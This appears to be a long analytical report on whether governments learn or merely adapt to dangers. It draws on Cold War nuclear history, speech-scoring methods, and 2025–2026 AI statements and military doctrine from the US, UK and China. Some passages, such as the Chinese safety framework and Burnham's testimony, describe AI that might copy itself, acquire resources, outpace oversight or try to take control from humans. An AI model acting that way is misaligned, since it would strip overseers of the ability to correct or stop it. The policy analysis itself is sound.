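Yazov's testimony is valuable because men who blamed Gorbachev for losing the Soviet Union had a strong reason to say that a better course existed. Their acquiescence at the time is weaker evidence, because officers in their position might have kept quiet whether or not they agreed. After a young German, Mathias Rust, landed a light aircraft beside the Kremlin in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to purge the armed forces. The defence minister resigned, courts tried more than 150 officers, and by the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced almost the entire high command. Yazov owed his post to this purge, and Zubok thinks Gorbachev chose him partly because he would not take a stand on arms control. Akhromeyev had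 tried to resign after Reykjavik, but stayed when Gorbachev appealed to his sense of duty.

English's best evidence of an alternative comes from an interview with General Makhmut Gareev. He said that he and Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, his superior on the General Staff under Brezhnev, had wanted to drop dependent states in the Third World, avoid the war in Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this was itself retrenchment. Gareev also spoke in the interview of smaller forces, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers.

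They are right about that, but Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, on the scale of the one that had produced Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs in the 1950s. He accepted the decline, but he wanted to cut back in order to compete better, not to end the rivalry. Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that the country could have afforded the programme, since some 80 per cent of its spending on science already went to the military. But governments do attempt things they cannot afford, as Gorbachev did with his own first plan.

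### After the Soviet Union

The Soviet economy worsened until the state collapsed, so we can't know whether Gorbachev's restraint would have outlasted the economic pressure for it. Russia kept some of what he had agreed. It stayed in the INF treaty until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile. But Russia dropped much of the thinking behind the treaty, and by the time Zubok wrote, its doctrine allowed the first use of nuclear weapons even against a conventional attack. Feffer's opinion piece *Learning from Gorbachev's Failures* describes how Vladimir Putin has repudiated Gorbachev's turn to the West.

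Structural adjustment easily explains the new doctrine. Russia's conventional forces were weak in the 1990s, which made nuclear threats more useful to it, and it rearmed once its economy recovered. The belief that nuclear threats serve no purpose had not become part of the state's routines. This was a failure of organisational learning, but it is poor evidence about what Gorbachev himself learned, because most of the officials who wrote the doctrine had not planned Reykjavik.

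### What economic pressure left open

Brooks and Wohlforth concede that ideas may explain particular decisions better than they explain the general move to retrench. This distinction fits most of the evidence. Decline made some retreat likely under any leader, and it discredited the old policy enough for people with other ideas to get a hearing. It did not determine which of their ideas the leadership would adopt. An exhausted government could have bargained for equal cuts, kept the Oka missile or saved its money for better weapons. In his survey of the research, *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, Jeremi Suri likewise argues that change on this scale needs both personal will and favourable circumstances.

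So the same government, and even the same man, can both adjust and learn. It is less clear how deep the learning went. Before he took office, Gorbachev said that the country needed faster growth to remain a great power, and until 1989 the new thinkers expected the country to remain one of two superpowers after the alliances had dissolved. If greatness was the goal throughout, leading the world towards disarmament was a new way to pursue it, and Nye might call even new thinking simple learning.

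The distinction between learning and adapting would still have mattered to the United States. A Soviet Union under Ogarkov and Gareev would probably have cut its army and left Afghanistan too, but it would have spent what it could preparing for the next round of the arms race.

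## What leaders say

Speeches are easy to give, so a government that has only adapted is about as likely to give most of them as one that has learned. But leaders also use speeches to explain their reasons, which rarely appear in budgets or organisation charts. A minister who closes a laboratory may fear a leak or may want the building, and nobody can tell which from the closure alone.

Political psychologists have studied how leaders talk for evidence of what they believe, since leaders control how they talk less easily than what they claim. One method scores the structure of a leader's reasoning, and another counts verbs.

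### Scoring the structure of an argument

Integrative complexity is a score for how someone reasons, regardless of what they conclude. It has two parts. Differentiation means recognising that a question has more than one side, and integration means connecting those sides, for instance as a trade-off. A researcher samples paragraphs from a leader's speeches and, where possible, removes clues to who is speaking. Trained coders then score each paragraph from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the scores for each period.

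| Score | What the coder looks for | Invented example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One view and no alternatives | "AI will make us rich, and its critics are fools." |
| 3 | Several sides, left unconnected | "AI will find new medicines, but it could also help somebody make a weapon." |
| 5 | Sides connected to each other | "Open release speeds up medicine and also arms attackers, so we must give up some of one to limit the other." |
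| 7 | Several connections under a wider principle | A passage on how that trade-off shifts as models improve, and what rule should govern releases as it does |

Coders give even scores to paragraphs that fall in between. The score does not measure fear of AI, since "AI will kill us all, and its defenders are fools" would also score 1. But a paragraph scores 5 only if the speaker connects different considerations, and Nye's complex learning starts when a government sees that its aims conflict. So if a leader's paragraphs about AI moved from 1 to 5 over two years, that would be some evidence of complex learning.

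The psychologist Peter Suedfeld explains in *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010) that the score describes a person's thinking in one situation at one time, not a fixed trait, so it should change when the person's thinking does. Philip Tetlock's *Integrative complexity of American and Soviet foreign policy rhetoric* (1985) tracked the score for both governments quarter by quarter from 1945 to 1983. Their statements tended to become simpler around major military interventions and more complex around agreements between the two. Their scores also tended to rise and fall together.

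So changes in the scores reflect something real, but not necessarily learning. A government that has decided to invade a country has good reason to stop discussing the arguments against it in public. The result also depends on whose speeches the researcher scores. In a study of Russia's decision to seize Crimea, summarised by the University of Maryland (2017), the defence minister's complexity score fell while Vladimir Putin's stayed the same.

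Computers can now do the scoring, so researchers can follow every speech a leader gives. In *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity*, a computer system distinguished fourteen classic works of philosophy from the words of political leaders, and from Donald Trump's rhetoric in particular. That is a fairly easy test. To detect learning, the system would have to find small changes within one politician's speeches.

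### Counting verbs

An operational code is a leader's set of beliefs about what politics is like and how to act in it. Nathan Leites introduced the idea in the early 1950s to study the Soviet Politburo, and Alexander George later turned it into ten questions. Five are about the political world, such as whether it is friendly or hostile, and five are about how to get results in it.

In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to answer these questions by counting verbs. A coder notes whether the subject of each verb is the speaker's own side or somebody else, then places the verb on a scale from conflict to cooperation. Punishing scores −3, threatening −2 and opposing −1, while supporting scores +1, promising +2 and rewarding +3. "China has cut off our supplies" would score −3 for others, and "we will offer them a treaty" would score +2 for self.

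The researcher measures how friendly the leader thinks the world is by subtracting the number of hostile verbs about others from the number of friendly ones and dividing by the total. Suppose a president's speeches before a crisis contain 12 friendly verbs and 28 hostile ones. The result is (12 − 28) / 40, or −0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1. If the next 40 verbs include 22 friendly ones and 18 hostile ones, the result is +0.1, and the president now describes a friendlier world. The same calculation for verbs about the leader's own side measures how cooperatively the leader thinks it best to act. If only that second number changes, the leader may have found new means without changing his picture of the world, which would fit simple learning.

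Akan Malici and Johnna Malici used this method in *The Operational Codes of Fidel Castro and Kim Il Sung* (2005). Both men had led Communist states for decades and both lost their Soviet patron, so if any leaders learned from the end of the Cold War, these two should have. Malici and Malici compared the leaders' statements from before and after the Cold War ended and found that both men's beliefs had stayed largely the same.

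Cuban policy still changed after Soviet subsidies stopped. Castro's government courted foreign investors and tourists, and in 1993 it let Cubans hold dollars. Structural adjustment predicts this combination of new policies and unchanged beliefs. However, Castro had a reason to keep sounding like a revolutionary whatever he believed, since the revolution was his claim to power. Kim died in 1994, so any change in his beliefs had little time to appear.

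The method has another limitation when the danger is AI, because it counts only what people and states do to each other. A leader could become terrified of losing control of AI, but the score would not change if they still described other governments the same way as before.

### Speechwriters and audiences

Most leaders do not write their own speeches, and all of them adjust what they say to their listeners. A new speechwriter could therefore change a leader's scores even if the leader's beliefs had not changed.

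Tetlock tested one version of this problem in 1981. American presidents speak in more complex terms in office than as candidates. Their complexity scores jumped soon after the inauguration and fell again as re-election approached. This fits a change of audience much better than learning how hard the job is, which should raise the scores gradually. Private meetings have audiences too. Ariel Levi and Tetlock studied the conferences at which Japan's leaders decided on war in 1941. The leaders reasoned in simpler terms when working out policy among themselves than when presenting it to the emperor.

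The best reply to the objection that speechwriters invent a leader's public views comes from comparing what one leader said in public and in private. Jonathan Renshon did this for John F. Kennedy in *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009) and found that Kennedy's public and private operational codes, meaning his general views of politics, largely matched. But Kennedy is only one president, and a leader whose general views are the same in public and in private can still exaggerate or hide what he thinks about a particular danger.

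### Four checks on a statement

These methods need many speeches, and most leaders have said little about AI risk. With only a few statements, an observer can ask four simpler questions, each about something that a government would be less likely to do if it only wanted to appear to have learned.

The first thing to check is whether the speaker explains how AI could cause harm. Anyone can say that AI has risks. A leader who says that AI systems are helping to build their successors faster than people can test them has at least absorbed an explanation, and has made a claim that listeners can check. A good briefing can supply that explanation, so this is weak evidence of learning by itself.

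A statement is better evidence if the audience dislikes it, because the speaker loses something by saying it. It also helps if the speaker says the same thing in private, where there are fewer people to impress. A leader who believes something should keep saying it after the summit or scandal that prompted it has passed. But repetition shows that a belief or slogan is stable without showing that it is new.

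The checks can be wrong. In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues objected, because the party taught that only capitalism would perish, and within weeks he returned to the old line. He had named the harm to people who didn't want to hear it, but he did not keep doing so. That same spring, according to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Soviet physicists warned the leadership that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable. Malenkov's retreat is therefore better evidence of his weak position than of a second change of mind. Nikita Khrushchev, who had attacked him over the remark, later took much the same view.

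### Trump and guardrails

Trump's statements on AI seemed to swing widely in the autumn of 2026, but he had conceded the main point before the swing began. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", while complaining of "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day, the same day as the "hoax" remark, he posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, as Boak (2026) reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

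Later that month Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. Before their talks on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Two days later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared the fear that AI will kill everybody to global warming and the Russia investigation, both of which he has also called hoaxes.

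In November Trump sounded milder. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He also called the dangers manageable, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). By 20 November he was saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026).

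None of these remarks describes how AI could cause harm. "Bad elements" might mean hackers, lost jobs or machines that nobody can switch off. Trump does explain a different danger: rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. That is a fear of a rival, which falls outside AI risk as defined here. On 14 September he claimed that his administration had stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This is hard to reconcile with the view that there is nothing to fear, but again he did not say what the danger was.

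By the audience check, Trump's scepticism is better evidence of what he believes than his openness to guardrails. As Boak notes, AI had become a political liability before the midterm elections, with many voters opposing data centres and worrying about jobs. Trump dismissed their worries anyway, though this will have pleased investors in AI. His remark about not minding guardrails came days after his party lost both the House and the Senate, the subject that opens CBS News' *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview* (2026). He also said he was open to working on safeguards with Democrats, which even a president who had learned nothing about AI would have had good reason to say after that defeat.

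There is a little evidence about what Trump's government does in private. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Roytburg reports that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. So his public statements were a poor guide to what American officials were willing to discuss. But officials may have worries that Trump does not share, or may just have wanted to hear what the Chinese would say.

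Trump was most consistent about staying ahead of China, which he talked about both in Ireland and on *60 Minutes*. In September he said harms "won't happen", and in November he said the dangers can be managed. This is the only change that might reflect a new belief, but it is small, and the election explains it at least as well as learning does.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who could question him, that humans must remain in control of AI. According to the committee's official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he read from a letter that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had sent him the day before.

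Burnham said that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that this seems to be speeding up development. If AI could eventually build better AI without people, which specialists call recursive self-improvement, its abilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the institute's doubts as well as its warning, including its statement that it remained "highly uncertain".

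Three days earlier, somebody had attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are good evidence that people misuse AI, but not that AI systems will escape human control, and Burnham discussed both dangers without distinguishing them.

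He proposed that the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails for it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
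- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. That would place a real burden on the companies, most of which are American, but little on Britain.

Burnham's listeners that day were fairly receptive. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about AI, chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Twelve days earlier, its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had argued that the most capable models were advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. In his transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne welcomes Burnham's principles as an echo of that report. Burnham also credited the word "guardrails" to Trump, which made the proposal more acceptable to the White House.

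On the Saturday before the hearing, Burnham had spoken privately to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office says he asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do. Someone trying to learn would ask those questions. But his office published this account, so it is weaker evidence than a private record not meant for outsiders. The companies also have a stake in the answers. US Vice President JD Vance said in September that their pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The institute's letter is a safer basis for Burnham's conclusion because the institute doesn't sell AI.

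Burnham's earlier record gives better evidence of change. Before Burnham took office, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. Burnham did not mention AI in a speech around the start of July, according to the University of Salford's *Manchesterism is the missing piece of a national AI policy* (2026). In September he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and by the end of November he was describing a "dangerous tipping point". Turnover cannot explain this change, because it occurred in one person.

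Burnham's new job might explain why he talks differently. The presidents Tetlock studied also changed how they talked as soon as they took office, and a prime minister about to chair the G20 needs a theme. Still, Burnham received expert warnings, asked about them and gave a specific reason for changing what he called Britain's posture, which is roughly the path from experience to belief that Levy describes. This is moderately good evidence that he has learned something about the danger, but weaker evidence of complex learning, because he presents safety and growth as compatible and has not said which should take priority if they conflict.

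### Xi and control

Xi has spoken about safe AI for longer than Burnham and more consistently than Trump. On 25 April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, and called for mobilising the whole country's resources behind it (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025). That September, in a message to an industry fair in Chongqing, he described AI as an international public good (Cao, Tan and Deng, *Global cooperation in AI highlighted*, 2025).

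Xi made his fullest statement on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (quoted by DW). He repeated the call for human control in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit where Trump opposed robust regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

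Xi lists ways to prevent harm but doesn't explain how the harm would come about. The word "control" is also ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of scholars, one contributor notes that "controllability" has long appeared in Chinese AI policy but can refer to political control or cybersecurity, among other things. So a censor who wants chatbots to avoid forbidden subjects and an engineer who wants to be able to shut down a model could both approve of Xi's sentence.

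The Shanghai audience had little reason to dislike the speech. China was launching an international AI organisation with 28 other countries that week, and an offer of shared safety rules suited the occasion. Xi also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far, according to an account from Renmin University of China (2026). Beijing often makes that complaint about American limits on chip sales. A government that wanted the chips and did not fear AI could have given the same speech.

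The Politburo session is more informative, because its members run the country and Xi doesn't need to win them over on AI governance. He raised safety there too, but he also called for a drive to catch up. When he addressed ministers in early 2026, he called AI an "epoch-making" transformation, and TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human race* emphasizes Chinese firms taking the lead. Neither occasion was truly private, since state media reported what the party wanted people to read.

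Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave superintelligence where it was. If that was Xi's private position, his public calls for new rules were partly for show. But Trump was defending his own refusal to act, so his claim is weak evidence of what Xi wanted.

Xi does best on repetition. His 2026 formula included monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which were already in the official Chinese account of the April 2025 session. He therefore probably did not take up the subject only for the Shanghai conference. But these statements also show no change of mind between 2025 and 2026. Xi may have learned about the danger earlier, or he may be repeating a phrase that his officials drafted and nobody has had a reason to remove.

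| Check | Trump | Burnham | Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a mechanism of harm | No, except for the harm of falling behind China | Yes, AI that builds better AI without people | No, and "control" has several meanings |
| Says it to an audience that dislikes it | His dismissals did so more than his talk of guardrails | No, the MPs largely agreed | Hardly, though he raised safety with the Politburo |
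| Says it in private | Officials talked to China, but his own views are unknown | He questioned company heads, by his office's account | Only Trump's doubtful report |
| Keeps saying it | Yes on China, less clearly on guardrails | Since September | Since at least April 2025 |

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the next meeting, in Miami, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before then. If Burnham asks in Miami for independent experts inside American laboratories, his host will be harder to persuade than his audiences so far, having just promised to oppose robust regulation.

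## Military doctrine and strategy papers

A prime minister can quickly promise that humans will stay in control of AI, but armed forces can keep that promise only if their planning, training and weapons purchases match it. These are all harder to change than a speech.

Declared doctrine is what a government publishes about how and when it would use force. Operational plans, which are nearly always secret, assign specific units to specific targets. Training shows what soldiers are ready to do under pressure, and procurement shows what their equipment will allow. Suppose a government declares that a person will approve every strike, then buys drones that pick their own targets when the enemy jams their radio link. In a war with heavy jamming, those drones would pick targets without a person's approval, despite the declared doctrine.

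A government that only wants to look careful can rewrite its declared doctrine and change nothing else. It is much less likely to make thousands of officers rehearse a policy it doesn't mean, or to buy weapons that fit it. So when doctrine, plans, training and procurement all agree, that is good evidence that the change isn't just for show. The government may still have adapted to its circumstances without learning about the danger, since an army that has run out of money may change all four at once.

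### The Soviet promise of 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the United Nations a message from Leonid Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. NATO made no such promise, because it relied on the threat of first use to deter a larger Soviet army.

After German reunification in 1990, the German Defence Ministry acquired about 25,000 East German military documents. It studied them and found that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had been preparing for a rapid attack deep into France. The Cold War International History Project (1992) published the study in English. In 1983, a year after the promise, the East German defence minister said the aim of an exercise called Soyuz-83 was for Pact troops to reach the French border within 15 days and the Spanish border within 35. At the same exercise, the Pact's commander,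 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, said that planners had to take into account the whole arsenal of weapons of mass destruction.

The documents are weaker evidence against the promise itself. Many exercises rehearsed nuclear strikes, either as a surprise first blow or as a reply, and one in 1980 gave a single group of armies about 840 nuclear weapons. But after 1981 the exercise papers contain no plans for nuclear use until 1988. The Soviet General Staff may have taken the promise seriously, or the East Germans may have destroyed the relevant files, as they did many others before reunification. An army that expected its tanks to reach Spain also had less need to fire nuclear weapons first, so the promise suited Soviet strategy whether or not Brezhnev had learned anything about nuclear war.

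Exercises can also show what a written plan hides. The Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* describes a 1964 Pact plan, found in Prague, for Soviet-led forces to advance to the Lyon area within nine days. The plan presented this advance as a response to a NATO strike. But armies that expect an attack practise defending against one, and the German study found that the Pact hardly did so before the mid-1980s. In 1984 one part of a five-part exercise in Czechoslovakia dealt with defence. The Pact held its first joint staff exercise on defence in 1985 and put the new principles into its orders only in September 1989. Gorbachev's new thinking took about four years to reach the orders, and the Pact kept its offensive plans alongside the defensive ones.

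The East German archives hold no record of how Soviet leaders would have decided to use nuclear weapons, and East German officials said they learned nothing about real Soviet planning outside the exercises. The documents show that the Pact was much more offensive than it claimed, but they do not prove that Brezhnev's promise was a lie.

### LeMay and the war plan of 1960

Declared policy and operational plans can also differ because leaders do not control the people who write the plans. In September 1957 Robert Sprague, a businessman leading a review of American defences for President Eisenhower, visited the headquarters of the nuclear bomber force in Omaha. General Curtis LeMay, who had run the force for nine years, showed him a map of its bases, marked with how long each had taken to get its planes into the air. Sprague concluded that no American bomber would escape if the first warning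 came when Soviet bombers crossed the radar line in Canada.

LeMay was unconcerned. He said his own reconnaissance flights would show him if the Soviet Union was massing its bombers, and that he would then destroy them on the ground. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered, "No it's not national policy, but it's my policy," as Sprague recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986).

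Sprague was speaking 29 years later. Jerome Wiesner, another member of the review, remembered a milder statement, in which LeMay said his job was to make it possible for the president to change his mind. Sprague replied that Wiesner had not been in the room. The difference matters because a general who keeps an option open for the president is still under the president's control.

Sprague told nobody in Washington what LeMay had said. He was amazed, but also relieved that somebody was willing to strike first if the bombers were so vulnerable. He did tell Eisenhower about the vulnerability, and by his account, nine months later more than 168 bombers could take off in time. So the government learned about the slow take-offs and corrected them, but it did not learn from Sprague that a general might start a war on his own authority.

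In 1960 U.S. military planners combined the country's nuclear war plans into a Single Integrated Operational Plan. The plan assigned three 80-kiloton bombs to a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki, with a combined twelve times the explosive power used on Nagasaki in 1945, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. An official estimate from the period put the likely dead at 108 million in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, as reported in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

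Part of the excess came from a technical rule. Unredacted cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg suggesting that planners wanted up to 97 per cent assurance of destroying the most important targets. If each weapon has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that three all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. A planner who follows the rule therefore assigns three weapons to a city where one would probably be enough, without anyone having to decide that the city warrants three.

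Eisenhower later reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. His science adviser and some senior commanders objected to it, and it appalled Robert McNamara when he became defence secretary in 1961. In June 1962 McNamara announced that the United States would aim at enemy forces and try to spare cities, but the first plan revised under him "remained massively destructive", according to the National Security Archive (2007). He had changed the declared doctrine faster than he could change the targeting. An outsider who found that plan might have taken the announcement for propaganda, although McNamara had also objected to the destruction in private.

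### Limited war between nuclear powers

India and Pakistan drew different lessons from their 1999 war, in which Pakistani troops seized heights near Kargil on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Khan and Jacobs find that Indian leaders took the war as proof that they could fight a limited war against a nuclear-armed neighbour. The war also led Indian leaders to call for a declared nuclear doctrine. India promised not to use nuclear weapons first but said little about who would order retaliation. Pakistan, shaken by foreign condemnation, thought secure command mattered more than published doctrine. It kept the option of first use and invested in a military staff to manage the arsenal, with personnel screening and electronic locks on the weapons. Pakistan's lesson would therefore be hard to find in its declared doctrine.

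India drew its next lesson from the mobilisation of 2001–02. Its main attack forces had taken about three weeks to reach the border, which gave Pakistan time to prepare and other countries time to intervene. The army devised the Cold Start doctrine to remove this delay. Smaller battle groups, supported by artillery to slow Pakistan's reserves, would cross the border within days and stop before Pakistan felt forced to use nuclear weapons. Readers could not have learned of Cold Start from India's published doctrine, and officials avoided confirming it for years, until the army chief, Bipin Rawat, acknowledged it in 2017.

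In 2011, without waiting for confirmation, Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that can carry a small nuclear warhead. Pakistan's tactical problem was that a threat to destroy Delhi over a shallow Indian incursion is hard to believe. The Nasr arguably solved this problem, because a threat to destroy Indian tanks on Pakistani soil is more credible.

The strategic risk is high. A missile with so short a range has to be close to the fighting, where advancing troops might capture it, so commanders would be under pressure to fire early or to ask for authority to do so. India's doctrine is to retaliate massively against any nuclear attack on its forces, even a small one, so Pakistan's use of the missile against a few tanks could lead to the destruction of its own cities.

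India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2019 and struck again with missiles and aircraft in May 2025, so the Nasr missile did not prevent limited attacks by other means. Its defenders can still point out that India has never launched Cold Start. Khan and Jacobs argue that governments should settle doctrine and command before they acquire new weapons. In South Asia, technology often came first, and outsiders, usually the United States, helped end almost every crisis.

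### What the Pentagon reviews

The danger of an accident has changed how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons. Its directive *Autonomy in weapon systems*, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and aims to reduce failures that could lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. Certain weapons need senior approval before development and again before they enter service. If engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms or targets, it needs new approval.

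The procedure is weaker than many people assume. According to Lawfare, the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra review. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. Either no weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or officials had waived the review, which the deputy defence secretary can do for an urgent military need.

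The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is broader. Its title begins with "Winning the Race", and its main goal is American dominance. But it says developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes research on understanding and controlling models and government tests for dangerous abilities. It would also require federally funded laboratories to use suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures address accidents and misuse without changing the goal. If officials came to them through experience, adopting them would be simple learning.

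In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in the AI strategy of the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Pentagon) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Few governments have ranked the two risks so openly.

Hegseth changed procedures to match. The armed forces are to receive new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. Testing and certification appear on a list of "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. On its face, that power could extend to the reviews required by the autonomous weapons directive, because the directive is a departmental rule rather than a law.

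In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, presented the previous AI strategy by saying that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", Joint Base San Antonio reported. Turnover is the simplest explanation for the change, since Hicks left with the Biden administration. Hegseth cites the pace of commercial AI and a race with adversaries, which suggests some structural adjustment too. He cites no test or accident showing that the old safeguards were unnecessary, so his strategy is poor evidence that anyone at the Pentagon changed their mind about the danger.

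The rest of the Pentagon has followed Hegseth's AI strategy. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued under it, tells leaders to "dismantle barriers". In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). When strategy, subordinate orders and new commands all favor speed, an observer can be fairly sure that speed is a real goal.

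### The revision of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. A yearly review could support organisational learning by turning one year's lessons into the next year's rules, but it could also provide a yearly occasion to loosen the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared the rules would be loosened, and wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how he would protect servicemembers if a quick update left less time for testing.

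The memorandum gives more weight to control than the January strategy does. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for research on these properties, standard testing methods and a test range for national security uses.

But it also demands a different kind of control, that no company be able to disable or alter a system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that in February the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A demand to be free of a supplier's restrictions shows that the government wants to command its weapons, but not that it fears they might stop following anyone's commands.

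Congress may make some of the procedures harder to waive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law, so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Officials could learn from such a database. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the office that would do much of the testing faces a large budget cut. Republicans accepted a text written mostly by Democrats, so the concern about control is bipartisan.

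### China's two sets of papers

China's most detailed document on AI risk is a civilian one, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The framework therefore describes how AI could cause harm, which Xi's speeches do not. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and gave more attention to misuse for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

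The revision suggests that Chinese specialists are still working on the problem and that their view of it is changing. It is weaker evidence about the state, because the framework only recommends procedures to developers and does not govern the People's Liberation Army.

Military writers have mostly treated AI as a way to win. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese strategists have since described wars in which AI speeds up decisions and directs swarms of drones. But when Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024, he found military and defence-industry experts who doubted that AI systems would be reliable enough in combat, or feared that they could cause escalation. Those experts were writing largely for colleagues, so their doubts are more credible than a diplomat's. Many of them, though, were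 asking about means, namely how to make AI work on the battlefield.

China's diplomats have asked for human control of military AI, including in a position paper in 2021. How much this would restrict China depends on which weapons would be prohibited. In 2018 China proposed that a weapon should count as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it had several features, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon. A ban using this definition would leave China free to build nearly any weapon with an off switch, so the request would do little to restrain it.

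### Britain's procedures and ambitions

Britain's Ministry of Defence published an AI strategy in June 2022 and a companion policy with "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its title. In November 2024 it added a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which makes named senior officers responsible for AI risks and requires teams to assess those risks throughout a system's life. Like the American directive, JSP 936 changes procedure to address the danger of unreliable AI.

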